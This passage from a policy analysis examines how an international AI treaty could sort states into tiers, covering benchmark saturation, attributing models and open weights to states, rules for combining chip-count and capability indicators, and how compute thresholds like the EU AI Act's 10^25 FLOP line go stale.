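Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly everything. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated that month, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The test had lasted about 14 months, so a treaty that adopted it at launch might have had no usable test by the time enough states ratified. The test also changed during those months, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

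That lifespan is short but not unusual. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. METR has had the same problem measuring time horizons. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, it described the expanded set as nearly saturated, and METR (2026) said it would need to design still longer tasks. It later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

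Replacing a test can move a state to a different tier. When METR switched to the larger set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed although the models had not. A treaty would need to name the body that writes new tests, require it to prepare them before the old ones become too easy, and have it run both sets on the same models so that it can convert the threshold to the new tests. The ECI method makes this conversion easier because it uses overlapping results to link old benchmarks to new ones. States would still need a rule for a model that crosses the threshold only on the new test. The treaty could, for example, keep the old result until the next scheduled assessment.

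Saturation is less of a problem for a pass-or-fail test. OpenAI says Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That score leaves no room to rank better models above Astra, but a treaty doesn't need such a ranking if its test is only whether a country has a model with a certain ability.

### Attributing a model to a state

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it. Unlike a chip, the file can be in many countries at once. Suppose a company headquartered in State A trains a model on rented chips in State B, a cloud operator in State C stores the weights and runs the model, and customers in State D use it over the internet. Each of the four states could arguably be counted as the one whose capability has grown.

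The developer's seat is the easiest to establish, because company registers show where it is. But a developer could move its headquarters to a state in a lower tier or do its work through a subsidiary. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and an American parent, so the treaty would need to specify which counts. If it used the ultimate parent's location, as the November 2026 American chip rule does for customers, Google DeepMind's models would count as American.

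The place of training matters for supervising a run in progress, because State B has the buildings that inspectors would want to visit. It is a poor guide to capability after the run ends, because the developer can then copy the weights out of the country and State B might not keep a copy. A developer could also split one run between data centres in two states, and neither would clearly be the place of training.

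Holding the weights corresponds most closely to danger. Whoever has the file can retrain the model, remove its refusals and run as many copies as their chips allow, without asking the developer. A rule based on holding would also count stolen models, but a government that has stolen a model won't declare it, and satellites can't detect a file. The cloud operator in State C may store encrypted weights that it can't use independently, so drafters should probably require practical control over the weights and not just physical possession.

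Attributing models to the states where they are used would move nearly every state to a higher tier, because customers almost everywhere can reach the leading models online. State D's access also depends on the developer, which can block accounts or refuse requests. Use is therefore a weak reason to place heavy duties on a government, although large customers may need their own rules.

Measuring a state by its models also raises the question of how much to count abilities that it took from elsewhere. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The division matters for predicting what China could build after an American slowdown, but it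 matters much less for deciding whether a state must admit inspectors, because a distilled model that can attack a power grid is as dangerous as one that a country built unaided.

### Open weights and the size of the lead

Suppose a developer in one state releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and the model exceeds the top-tier threshold. If the treaty attributes models to whoever holds the weights, every country with internet access could enter the top tier that day. States with no large data centre would have to accept resident inspectors and approval requirements for training runs that nobody there can conduct. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) wants governments to fund open models as public goods for poorer countries. Under this attribution rule, those countries would take on heavy legal obligations along with the models.

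The treaty would therefore have to exclude published weights when measuring every state except the developer's own. Without this exception, a state could escape the top tier by publishing its best model, which would spread the danger further. Modified versions need separate treatment. If the threshold is an ECI of 160 and a laboratory in State B improves an open model from 162 to 170, the treaty could count the new model for State B, because the increase is State B's work. A trivial change that leaves the score at 162 should not count. Drafters would have to set a minimum improvement larger than the error in the index.

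The faster open models catch up, the sooner this problem arises. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open models were three to six months behind the frontier. It also reports Epoch AI's estimate of a six to seven month gap between GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives a lag of six to seven months for Chinese models in general, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow closely behind American ones.

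Other measures give quite different results. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put China only 3% behind the US on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware found the best Chinese model 18 points behind the best American one on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

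| Comparison | Reported by | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model, LiveBench | The Business Times | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis index | Tom's Hardware | 47 against 65 |

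The last two comparisons show that a treaty which defined its tiers by percentage distance from the leader could classify China differently depending on the test. They don't show that China fell behind during the autumn, because they involve different models and tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. Gaps measured in months are easier to compare, but they may understate how far open models lag, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag to nine months.

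If the best American model crosses a fixed capability threshold in January and these lags persist, an equally good open-weight model would appear between April and August, and the best Chinese model would cross the threshold in July or August. A fixed threshold at the frontier would therefore separate the two leading states for only about half a year. After that, anyone could download a model that exceeds it, and a rule that excludes open weights would keep other states out of the top tier even though their laboratories have access to the same capability.

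### Where each kind of indicator helps

Capability indicators have the advantage of directly measuring what the treaty is meant to address, without relying on the loose link between hardware and capability. Stauffacher also argues that rules based on what a system can do apply equally to American, Chinese and European models, which makes them easier for rivals to negotiate. He would combine demonstrated capability with a training compute threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, though he proposes this for AI systems and not for states.

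Recent events at Anthropic give this case some support. METR studied the company for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. An inspector who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the change. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A treaty body would need a right to see such evidence even if it could not publish it.

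Benchmarks can still exaggerate practical ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark forecasts suggest. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement, and its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A general index could therefore place a state too high. This objection is weaker for a realistic hacking test, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded.

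The main argument for measuring inputs is still that they give early warning, which matters more because developers may keep a finished model to themselves for months. Anthropic finished training one of its internal models in July 2026 and still had not released it in early November, so an index of public models would have understated American capability throughout that period. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model once it has access, and it doesn't test every important model. Chips and buildings give more notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months and the fastest planned construction of one at gigawatt scale at 12 months.

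Finke also describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in deciding when a treaty should relax its limits, and the same trade-off applies here. A test for dangerous abilities measures the risk more directly than a chip count does, but it gives rivals more to dispute, such as the test harness and the number of runs. Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability for his purpose, assuming that the parties take the danger very seriously. An automatic rule should probably put verifiability first, because a state that can plausibly reject the measurement has little reason to accept the duties that follow.

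A hybrid treaty could place states in tiers by compute, so that inspectors have premises and legal access before a large training run begins. It could reserve dangerous-ability tests for two situations in which a chip count is likely to be misleading. If a state has few chips but one of its developers has a model that passes, the state would move to a higher tier. If a state has many chips and claims to use them for harmless work, poor test results would support the claim but should not be enough to exempt the state, because its developers could use the same chips to train a more capable model the following month.

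## Combining several indicators into one decision

If a treaty uses both chip counts and model tests to assign tiers, the two indicators will sometimes place the same country in different tiers. An automatic rule must produce a single yes or no on whether to reclassify the country, so the drafters must decide in advance how to resolve these conflicts.

Treaty drafters can combine indicators in four basic ways. Under an any-of rule, a state moves to a higher tier as soon as one indicator reaches its threshold. An all-of rule requires every indicator to reach its threshold. A k-of-n rule requires a minimum number, such as two out of three. A composite score merges the indicators into one weighted figure, which the treaty body compares with a single threshold.

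Dividing each indicator by its own threshold makes the rules easier to compare. If the threshold is 1 million H100-equivalents, a country with 1.5 million has a ratio of 1.5. With three indicators, the any-of rule depends only on the highest ratio, the all-of rule on the lowest and the two-of-three rule on the middle one. A composite depends on all three and is the only option that lets a large surplus on one indicator offset a shortfall on another.

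### How often each rule goes wrong

An indicator gives a false positive when it puts a state over the threshold even though the state doesn't belong in the higher tier, and a false negative when it misses a state that does. Suppose a treaty uses three indicators with independent errors, each with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. These rates are invented for illustration.

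Under the any-of rule, a state that doesn't belong in the higher tier stays where it is only if all three indicators are right, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The rule wrongly moves it up in the other 27.1% of cases. The rule misses a state that does belong only if all three indicators miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The all-of rule wrongly moves up 0.1³ = 0.1% of states that don't belong and misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of those that do. The two-of-three rule wrongly moves a state up if exactly two indicators give false alarms (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation gives 10.4% for misses.

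| Rule | Wrongly moved up, independent errors | Missed, independent errors | Wrongly moved up, half-shared errors | Missed, half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Any of three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 5.1% | 34.4% |

These rates apply only to states near the thresholds, since no plausible error would put a country without data centres in the top tier. If ten states are near the thresholds and four of them belong in the higher tier, the any-of rule wrongly moves up 1.6 states on average and misses almost none of the four. The all-of rule misses about two of the four. The two-of-three rule makes the fewest errors in total, about 0.6.

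The last two columns of the table show how each rule performs if the indicators are not independent. In this scenario, all three indicators give the same answer half the time, right or wrong, because they rely on the same data, and they err independently the rest of the time. Every rule then performs more like a single indicator. The any-of rule worsens most, because its main advantage was that it hardly ever missed a state.

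Indicators in an AI treaty are likely to have correlated errors. If a government hides a data centre, the country's declared chip stock, largest cluster and measured power may all come out too low. Benchmark scores also overlap. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, cite earlier work in which three underlying components explained 97% of the variation in models' scores. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks' errors overlap, but a dozen benchmarks may provide far fewer than a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Drafters would gain more from three indicators with different sources, such as customs records, electricity use and a hacking test, than from three ways of counting the same chips.

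### What an average can hide

Composite scores raise a different problem when a state is high on some indicators and low on others. The three states below are invented, and each figure is the state's compute stock, largest cluster or model capability divided by the threshold for that indicator.

| State | Stock | Cluster | Capability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratios of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
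| E | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.65 | one |
| F | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.68 | one |
| G | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | two |

State E's one very large cluster raises its arithmetic mean to (0.3 + 3.0 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 1.2, which moves the state up a tier. Its geometric mean, the cube root of 0.3 × 3.0 × 0.3, is only 0.65, which keeps it in the lower tier. State F has a cluster twice the threshold, but this doesn't show in either average. State G passes two of the three tests but stays in the lower tier under both averages.

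The geometric mean therefore favours states that are weak on one indicator, and a government could exploit this. Halving any one of three ratios lowers their geometric mean by about 21%, however small that ratio already was. State E could halve its capability ratio by moving a few researchers abroad, which would be much easier than closing half its giant cluster. If any ratio is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so a country with a vast stock of chips but no models of its own would never move up a tier.

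Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that power means, a family of averages, still let one indicator compensate for another once the data have been mathematically transformed. Both averages here belong to that family. Drafters who want no compensation at all have to count thresholds instead of averaging.

### Units and weights

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual for country scores of this kind, requires indicators in different units to be normalised, or put on a common scale, before they are combined. Otherwise, the choice of units can change how countries rank. Suppose a climate treaty moves countries to stricter emission duties when their income per head plus their emissions per head passes a threshold. One country has an income of $20,000 per head and emits 4 tonnes, and another has $8,000 and emits 14. With income in thousands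 of dollars, they score 24 and 22, so the richer country graduates first. With income in tens of thousands, they score 6 and 14.8, and the order reverses.

Dividing by a threshold is one version of what the OECD handbook calls distance to a reference. If the reference is fixed, a state's score changes only when its own data change. The handbook's alternatives suit league tables better than treaties. Min-max scaling, for instance, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, so China would score roughly 0.14, and that score would halve if American compute doubled and China's stayed the same. With rankings, a state can rise only if another falls.

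A treaty about dangerous capability should not scale indicators by population or income, because a million H100s can train the same model in a country of five million people as in one of five hundred million. This departs from the handbook, which recommends such scaling to compare large and small countries fairly.

Weights are harder to settle. The OECD calls them "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. In a sum, they also determine how much of one indicator offsets another. If stock has a weight of 50% and cluster size 25%, two units of cluster size offset one unit of stock. For State E, the arithmetic score is 0.3 + 2.7 × the weight on clusters, so the state moves to the higher tier if that weight is at least about 26%. An equal split moves it up, but a weight of 25% does not. Any government that can do this calculation will negotiate over the weights with its own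 tier in mind.

Correlated indicators also distort weights. If stock and cluster size each get a third of the weight and largely measure the same thing, that thing gets two thirds. The OECD doesn't think statistics alone can settle whether this is double counting. It gives the example of two indicators of business readiness for the internet, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. They had a correlation of 0.88 but might still measure different aspects of adoption. Stock and cluster size are a similar pair, because stock limits how much AI a country can run and cluster size limits the largest model it can train at one site.

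Drafters could at least test a composite before adopting it, as the handbook advises, by recalculating it with other plausible weights, scales and formulas. If a country changes tier in many of these versions, its classification depends more on the formula than on its chips.

In an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues built a composite score for AI models. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Each benchmark score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's composite score is the weighted sum minus 5.25.

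The threshold is the score of a chosen reference model. In the paper's example, that model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. According to the paper, a regulator could replace the statistical weights with roughly 25% for each benchmark and probably lose little accuracy.

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would run the cheap tests first and stop testing any model that does badly, such as one that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. No later score could then make up for a low score on an early test. A hypothetical model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 75% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would escape further testing, even though its composite would be 2.8, far above GPT-4o's. A developer could therefore avoid further testing by deliberately failing one early test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the risk to developers' reputations to deter them from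 doing this, and would let a regulator's higher score override the developer's. But a government trying to keep inspectors out would worry less about how its models look to customers.

### Combination rules in AI law

The EU AI Act uses an any-of rule that involves considerable judgement. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, considering criteria in Annex XIII.

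Those criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's inputs and outputs, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment" of them but gives no weights or passing score. A single criterion may be enough, since the Commission says elsewhere that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The Commission can also amend the list itself, according to its *Article 52* page.

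Outside experts have tried to make parts of this measurable. For example, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, cited an internal document in reporting that the Commission had de-prioritised rules on the designation criteria. The EU design works without such rules because companies in the EU market already answer to the Commission. Rival states would be much less willing to let an agency move them up a tier based on an overall assessment, so a treaty could borrow the numerical half of the EU rule more easily than the Annex.

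California uses an all-of rule for its heavier duties, which apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to this group.

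Revenue shows whether a company can afford the duties but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded in the same statute that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A treaty that copied the test would impose heavy duties only on states with both a large compute stock and a high national income. It would exempt a poor country with a huge foreign-owned data centre, even though inspectors would certainly want to see that site. National income seems a better basis for deciding who pays for inspections.

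An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also used an all-of rule. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. These conditions overlap heavily. At 40% utilization and 16-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a training run would reach both thresholds at the same point if an hour cost about $1.43. At lower prices, a model could pass the compute threshold and still fall outside the bill. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a 2024 draft by Chinese scholars that covers models at a certain level of "compute, parameters, or scale of use". This wording suggests an any-of rule but includes no figures.

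Stauffacher pairs training compute with demonstrated capability. If both were required, the rule would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. He takes inspiration from the rules for globally important banks, which combine numerical thresholds with judgement about matters such as how hard a bank would be to replace.

### Matching the rule to the duty

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, explains that a label that is too broad burdens developers who pose little danger, while one that is too narrow leaves serious dangers unaddressed. A drafter has to weigh these two harms. For the ten borderline states above, assuming independent errors, any-of beats two-of-three if missing a state does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as wrongly moving one up. All-of beats two-of-three only if wrongly moving a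 state up does more than about nine times as much harm as missing one.

This supports an any-of rule for a duty to report. A state that files an unnecessary declaration loses some staff time, while a state that the rule misses may have a large data centre that nobody else knows about. A more burdensome duty doesn't necessarily need a stricter rule, although California's law follows that logic, because the choice depends on the ratio between the harm of wrongly including a state and the harm of missing one. Resident inspectors are expensive and intrusive for a state that shouldn't have them, but their absence is also far more dangerous in a state that should. An all-of rule that misses nearly half of those states would be hard to defend for the duty that matters most. Two-of-three looks like a reasonable compromise for resident inspections.

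Separate rules for separate duties can largely preserve the tiers if every duty uses the same indicators and thresholds and only the required number changes. Any state that meets two thresholds has also met one, so duties are added in a fixed order. State E would file declarations, and State G would file them and also accept the duties that require two thresholds. If reporting instead depended on chips, audits on electricity and inspections on model tests, states could end up with any of eight combinations of duties, and "top tier" would mean very little.

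A treaty can also screen widely and then check the results. Vanschoren would reserve the costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. For states, an any-of screen could trigger a one-off inspection instead of a change of tier. If the inspection cleared 90% of wrongly flagged states and 5% of correctly flagged ones, the treaty would wrongly move 2.7% of the states that don't belong in the tier and miss 5.8% of those that do. A two-of-three rule has about the same rate of wrongful moves but misses 10.4%. The drawback of inspections is that a state must admit inspectors before anyone has established that it belongs in the tier.

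The better choice changes again when indicators have unequal error rates. Suppose a hacking test, where a pass is stronger evidence than a fail, has a false-positive rate of 1% and misses 40% of dangerous cases, while a chip count has a false-positive rate of 5% and misses 20%. If either result is enough to move a state up a tier, and the errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is about 6% and about 8% of dangerous cases are missed. Requiring both results would miss more than half of the states that belong in the higher tier. For a treaty that uses a chip count and a test of dangerous abilities, letting either result move a state up is therefore the better choice, even when the higher tier carries fairly heavy duties.

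## Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold of 1 million H100-equivalents would put only a few countries in the example treaty's top tier today. Countries keep adding chips, so more and more of them will cross a fixed threshold, and drafters who worry about this will want to raise it from time to time. But developers also keep learning to train equally good models with less computing, so countries below the threshold will become able to do what once required crossing it. Drafters who worry more about this will want to lower the threshold periodically instead.

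### How fast a number goes stale

By Epoch AI's count, the combined peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A country that kept pace would pass the threshold after one year if it started with 400,000 H100-equivalents, and after two if it started with 150,000. The roughly 8 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China are enough to put at most about eight other countries over the threshold now. If that stock also grew 2.6-fold a year, the maximum would rise to about 20 after one year and 54 after two. The true numbers would be lower, since chips aren't spread evenly across countries.

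The second trend is growth in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing. Scher and colleagues cite research in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve after two years what required 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. They infer that the minimum size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks just as fast. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after a year and to less than one after three. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is a large part of why Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research as well as hardware.

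Their training ban, at 10^24 FLOP, includes a margin for such progress. The limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when they wrote. Threefold progress each year would use up that margin in 12 months.

The threefold rate is an average, and progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of progress at the average rate. The rate also describes training, whereas a national stock is used much of the time to run finished models. And a country benefits only if its developers know the new methods, some of which companies keep secret.

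Even a modest disagreement about the rate matters, because the error compounds. The table shows, for three illustrative rates, the stock that would match what 1 million H100-equivalents could do at the start.

| Years after the start | Efficiency doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 333,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 111,000 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 12,300 | 3,900 |

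No single threshold can correct for both growing chip stocks and rising efficiency. Suppose chip stocks grow 2.6-fold and efficiency triples each year. After two years, drafters would have to raise the threshold to 6.8 million to keep roughly the same states in the top tier. To mark the same capability, they would have to lower it to 111,000, which is smaller by a factor of about 60.

### Four ways to write the number

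The treaty could fix the threshold permanently, index it to a published trend, define it as a share of the world total or of the leading state's stock, or let a body revise it. The first three need no further decisions, so they are easy to compare. Suppose State H's stock grows in line with the world total, from 400,000 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents in two years, while State J's stays at 200,000.

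| Design | Threshold at the start | Threshold after two years | State H | State J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 1 million | 1 million | moves up | stays |
| Indexed to efficiency, tripling each year | 1 million | 111,000 | moves up | moves up |
| 2.3% of the world's stock | 1 million | 6.8 million | stays | stays |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to negotiate and to predict. The top tier grows under it, but that isn't obviously a fault, because State H has more than twice the computing power that once put a country in that tier. The threshold's fault is that it misses State J, which can do far more than before.

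State J crosses the indexed threshold after about a year and a half without buying a chip. Its government would surely resent that, and it would have reason to dispute the index, since a rate of twofold a year instead of threefold would give it about ten more months. The parties would therefore have to name the institution that publishes the rate, freeze its method and limit how far one revision can move the threshold. They would also need a floor, because at threefold a year the threshold drops below 10,000 H100-equivalents in a little over four years, and satellites can't reliably find facilities much smaller than that. By then many countries might qualify for resident inspectors, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between them.

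A relative threshold avoids this crowding. If the threshold is 2.3% of the world's chip stock, no more than 43 countries can be above it at once, however many chips they buy. The evidence on how such rules behave comes from AI models, not states. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds and how many will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. A regulator could apply the relative rule by publishing a threshold based on the largest existing model and keeping it fixed for three months, so developers would know in advance whether a model would exceed it.

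To make the forecast, they assumed that the computing used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. They compromised between the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold, giving the latter three times the weight. They then set aside 40% of the total for training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The median results of 1,000 simulations were:

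| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

The first two rows are cumulative and the third isn't, which exaggerates the contrast. But the medians still imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, compared with a steady 14 to 16 under the relative rule. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, the real counts all fell within its 90% ranges, but the ranges were wide. In 2021, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice the method's median of 9. Their database also leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low.

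A steady caseload helps a regulator with a fixed staff. It would also help a treaty body, which can't train new inspectors every time another country builds a data centre. But the forecast is for the number of models, and fifteen models a year could all come from two countries, so it can't be used to predict how many states a relative rule would catch.

A relative rule also makes each country's tier depend on what others do. The example threshold is about 2.3% of the world's chip stock and about 3.2% of the American stock. If the United States doubled its stock and other countries' stocks stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about 1.7 million chips under the world-share rule and 2 million under the leader rule. A country with 1.5 million chips would fall below either threshold without giving any up, so an American building programme could release an ally from inspection. Another weakness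 of the world-share rule is that someone must count every country's chips, including those of countries outside the treaty, whereas the leader rule requires accurate totals only for the leader and the state being classified.

The more serious objection is that a state can become more dangerous in absolute terms without being reclassified. State H's share of the world's stock never changes, so it stays in the middle tier while its stock grows almost sevenfold. If efficiency also triples each year, that stock can train models that would once have needed about 60 times the state's original capacity. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its distance to the frontier. Scher and colleagues address a related suggestion, that a treaty could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.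 They reply that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their proportion.

For a treaty about catastrophes, an absolute threshold seems a safer basis for a state's tier than one measured relative to the leading countries. The case for a relative threshold is that if the leading countries use their better models to repair software, an attack that would have succeeded in 2026 may fail in 2028, and a country two years behind may be less of a threat than its chip count suggests. This might eventually be true of hacking. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be true soon enough, because attackers could have capable models before defenders have repaired everything, and they suggest that defence against biological weapons may never catch up. The relative measure could still decide which top-tier states inspectors visit first.

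### The EU's line at 10^25

Having a body revise the threshold by decision seems like the sensible alternative, because the body can consider trends and notice a sudden jump. Pistillo and colleagues say that a training compute threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. The European Union has such a mechanism. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without reopening the whole text.

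The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for changing the threshold, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to mark a constant level of capability, while growing training runs are a reason to raise it if it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day.

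The number of models above the threshold grew quickly. Kumar and Manning list four by the end of 2023 and 24 a year later, and put the total at about 30 in April 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany had pressed that year for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September.

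In October the Commission's research centre published six studies on general-purpose models, including work on training compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In November the Commission proposed a package of amendments to its digital laws, known as the Omnibus, that did not raise the compute threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

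LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of additional models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July, left the threshold at 10^25. They postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but the duties for the largest models continued as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

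Almost everyone in this dispute who called the threshold outdated meant that it was too low. Yet if efficiency tripled each year, 10^25 operations in the spring of 2026 could do what about 1.6 × 10^26 did two and a half years earlier, when the threshold was new. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have had to cut the threshold to about 6 × 10^23. That would have covered far more companies, including many that nobody considers dangerous, so understandably no government asked for it. But the pressure on whoever might revise the threshold came almost entirely from those who would bear the duties, and in a treaty those would be the states themselves.

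The Commission hesitated even though the law required it to act when necessary and two of the largest member states were asking for a change. Its caution may have been reasonable, since companies need predictable rules. But an instruction to revise "when necessary" leaves somebody to decide when that is, and rival governments would find it harder to agree on this than the Commission did, because the Commission could act on its own.

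In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers by country group, and it too raised its limits repeatedly as processors improved. This makes some sense for export controls, because refusing to sell a machine achieves little once the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. But the calculations a foreign weapons laboratory can do on that machine don't become less dangerous. A treaty that assigns duties to states has less reason to raise its threshold as chips improve, because inspectors can still visit a data centre full of ordinary chips.

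### Who could change the number in the AI drafts

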